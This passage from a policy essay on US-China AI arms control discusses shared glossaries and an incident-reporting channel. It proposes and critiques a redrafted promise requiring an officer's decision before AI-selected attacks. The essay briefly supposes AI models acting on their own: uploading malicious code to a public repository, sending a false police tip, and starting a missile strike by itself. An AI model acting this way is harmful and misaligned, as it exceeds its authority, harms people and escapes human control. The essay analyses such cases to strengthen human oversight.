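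Bilingual glossaries can help negotiators spot differences in meaning between translated terms. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Its participants have worked on a shared glossary of AI terms. A glossary could show negotiators in advance that *shikong* sometimes covers the spread of dangerous knowledge, while "loss of control" usually does not. It might have caught the change from *renshidao* to *chengren* in 1979. But either government can disown a text that scholars wrote, and agreeing on what "human control" means in two languages does not establish how much of it an attack requires.

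In 2015, five nuclear powers, with China as chair, published an official glossary of 227 nuclear terms. The American and Chinese governments still described "strategic stability" differently in May 2026.

Agreed examples are closer to the disputes that governments have. For the incident channel, the two sides could agree that a model uploading malicious code to a public repository requires a warning within 24 hours, and that a false police tip does not. That would settle whether such events were "serious". China would still need a way to learn that an American model had uploaded the code, and the American government would need American companies to report it.

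### Redrafting the Shenzhen promise

In the narrowest version that AsiaOne reports, Bessent said that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without "a human being involved". The story also mentions "other safeguards" but does not describe them. A more precise text might read as follows, with invented figures:

1. This promise covers every attack in which a machine selects or proposes the target. An attack is any use of a weapon or computer program that the user expects to injure people or to destroy or disable property. The promise applies to everyone acting for either government.
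2. Before each attack, an officer must examine the target, the evidence for it and the likely harm to civilians, and then decide whether to attack. One decision may cover only targets within one kilometre of each other, and it expires after 30 minutes.
3. A weapon may fire without such a decision at an uncrewed missile, shell or drone that is flying towards a crewed ship or base. A person must have switched the weapon on and must be able to switch it off.
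4. A ship's gun that fires at an incoming missile complies. A missile strike that an AI system starts by itself does not, and neither does a strike on 100 targets that an officer approved as a list without examining each one. Clauses 1 to 3 decide all other cases.
5. Either government may ask about an attack or a weapon, and the other must answer in writing within 30 days. Neither may adopt a new reading of this text until they have discussed it for 90 days.

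The first clause drops the word "major", so it covers sinking one patrol boat or blacking out a city for an hour. It refers to "a machine", so nobody can argue about whether a system is "SI" or ordinary software. The phrase "everyone acting for either government" covers intelligence agencies, which the word "military" might leave out.

But a naval mine also picks its target, and no officer approves the explosion. The United States and China both keep naval mines, so they would probably want an exception for them, and a manufacturer might then describe a drone that waits on the seabed for passing ships as a mine. The word "expects" also leaves some room for reinterpretation. After a cyberattack shut down a hospital, a commander could claim that he had expected it only to copy files.

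The second clause replaces "involved" with a specific task. An officer could no longer comply by pressing a button whenever a light came on. The clause would also bar a commander from sending drones to hunt for radars in a set area unless an officer approved each attack. The American directive allows such weapons after senior review, so the Pentagon might well refuse this clause. The two governments would then have to argue openly about how large an area one person can control, an argument they can avoid under Bessent's wording.

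"Examine" is still vague. A government could say that an officer had examined a target after looking at it for three seconds. If the text required a full minute, an army could show one officer 20 targets on one screen and count the same minute for each.

Without the exception for automatic defence, a crew would have to approve every shot at an incoming missile, which would be absurd. But the exception could also protect a navy that sailed a ship towards another country's surveillance drones and let its guns shoot them down, on the grounds that the drones were flying "towards" the ship. Setting a maximum range would help, though a ship could still move closer.

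Listing clear cases protects against arguments that a ship's gun is illegal or that approving a long list is enough. It may also encourage the opposite argument, that anything missing from the list is allowed, much as the Republican staff argued about lasers and Article V of the ABM Treaty. The last sentence of clause 4 is meant to prevent that reading. Somebody might still split a list of 100 targets into ten lists of ten, but clause 2 would apply to each list.

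Under a clause like the fifth, the Reagan administration would have had to present its broad reading to the Soviet side before announcing it on *Meet the Press*. A determined government could still wait out the 90 days, or reply only that its officers had followed the rules. It could also send dozens of questions about a rival's newest weapon to find out how it works, so the text might need to limit the number of questions. The two governments could hold these discussions in the September dialogue, since neither has given it a more specific task.

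| Case | Bessent's narrowest version | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| An officer approves each AI-selected target in seconds | Allowed | Disputable, because of "examine" |
| Drones choose radars to attack across a large area | Disputable | Forbidden unless an officer decides on each attack |
| A ship's gun fires at incoming missiles | Allowed | Allowed |
| An AI warning persuades a president to launch nuclear weapons | Allowed | Not covered, if people chose the targets |

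The wording does not cover the nuclear case because the AI system reports an attack but does not propose a target. Covering that case would take a separate clause about warnings, perhaps one requiring a second source of information that does not depend on the same AI system.

None of these clauses would let China or the United States check whether the other's officers had examined a target. Each military could record its approvals and send the other a daily digital fingerprint of the records, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. After a disputed attack, it could release the relevant record for comparison. A match would show that nobody had changed the record since the code was sent, but not that the record was true when it was written. Neither military is likely to release such records while the two are fighting each other.
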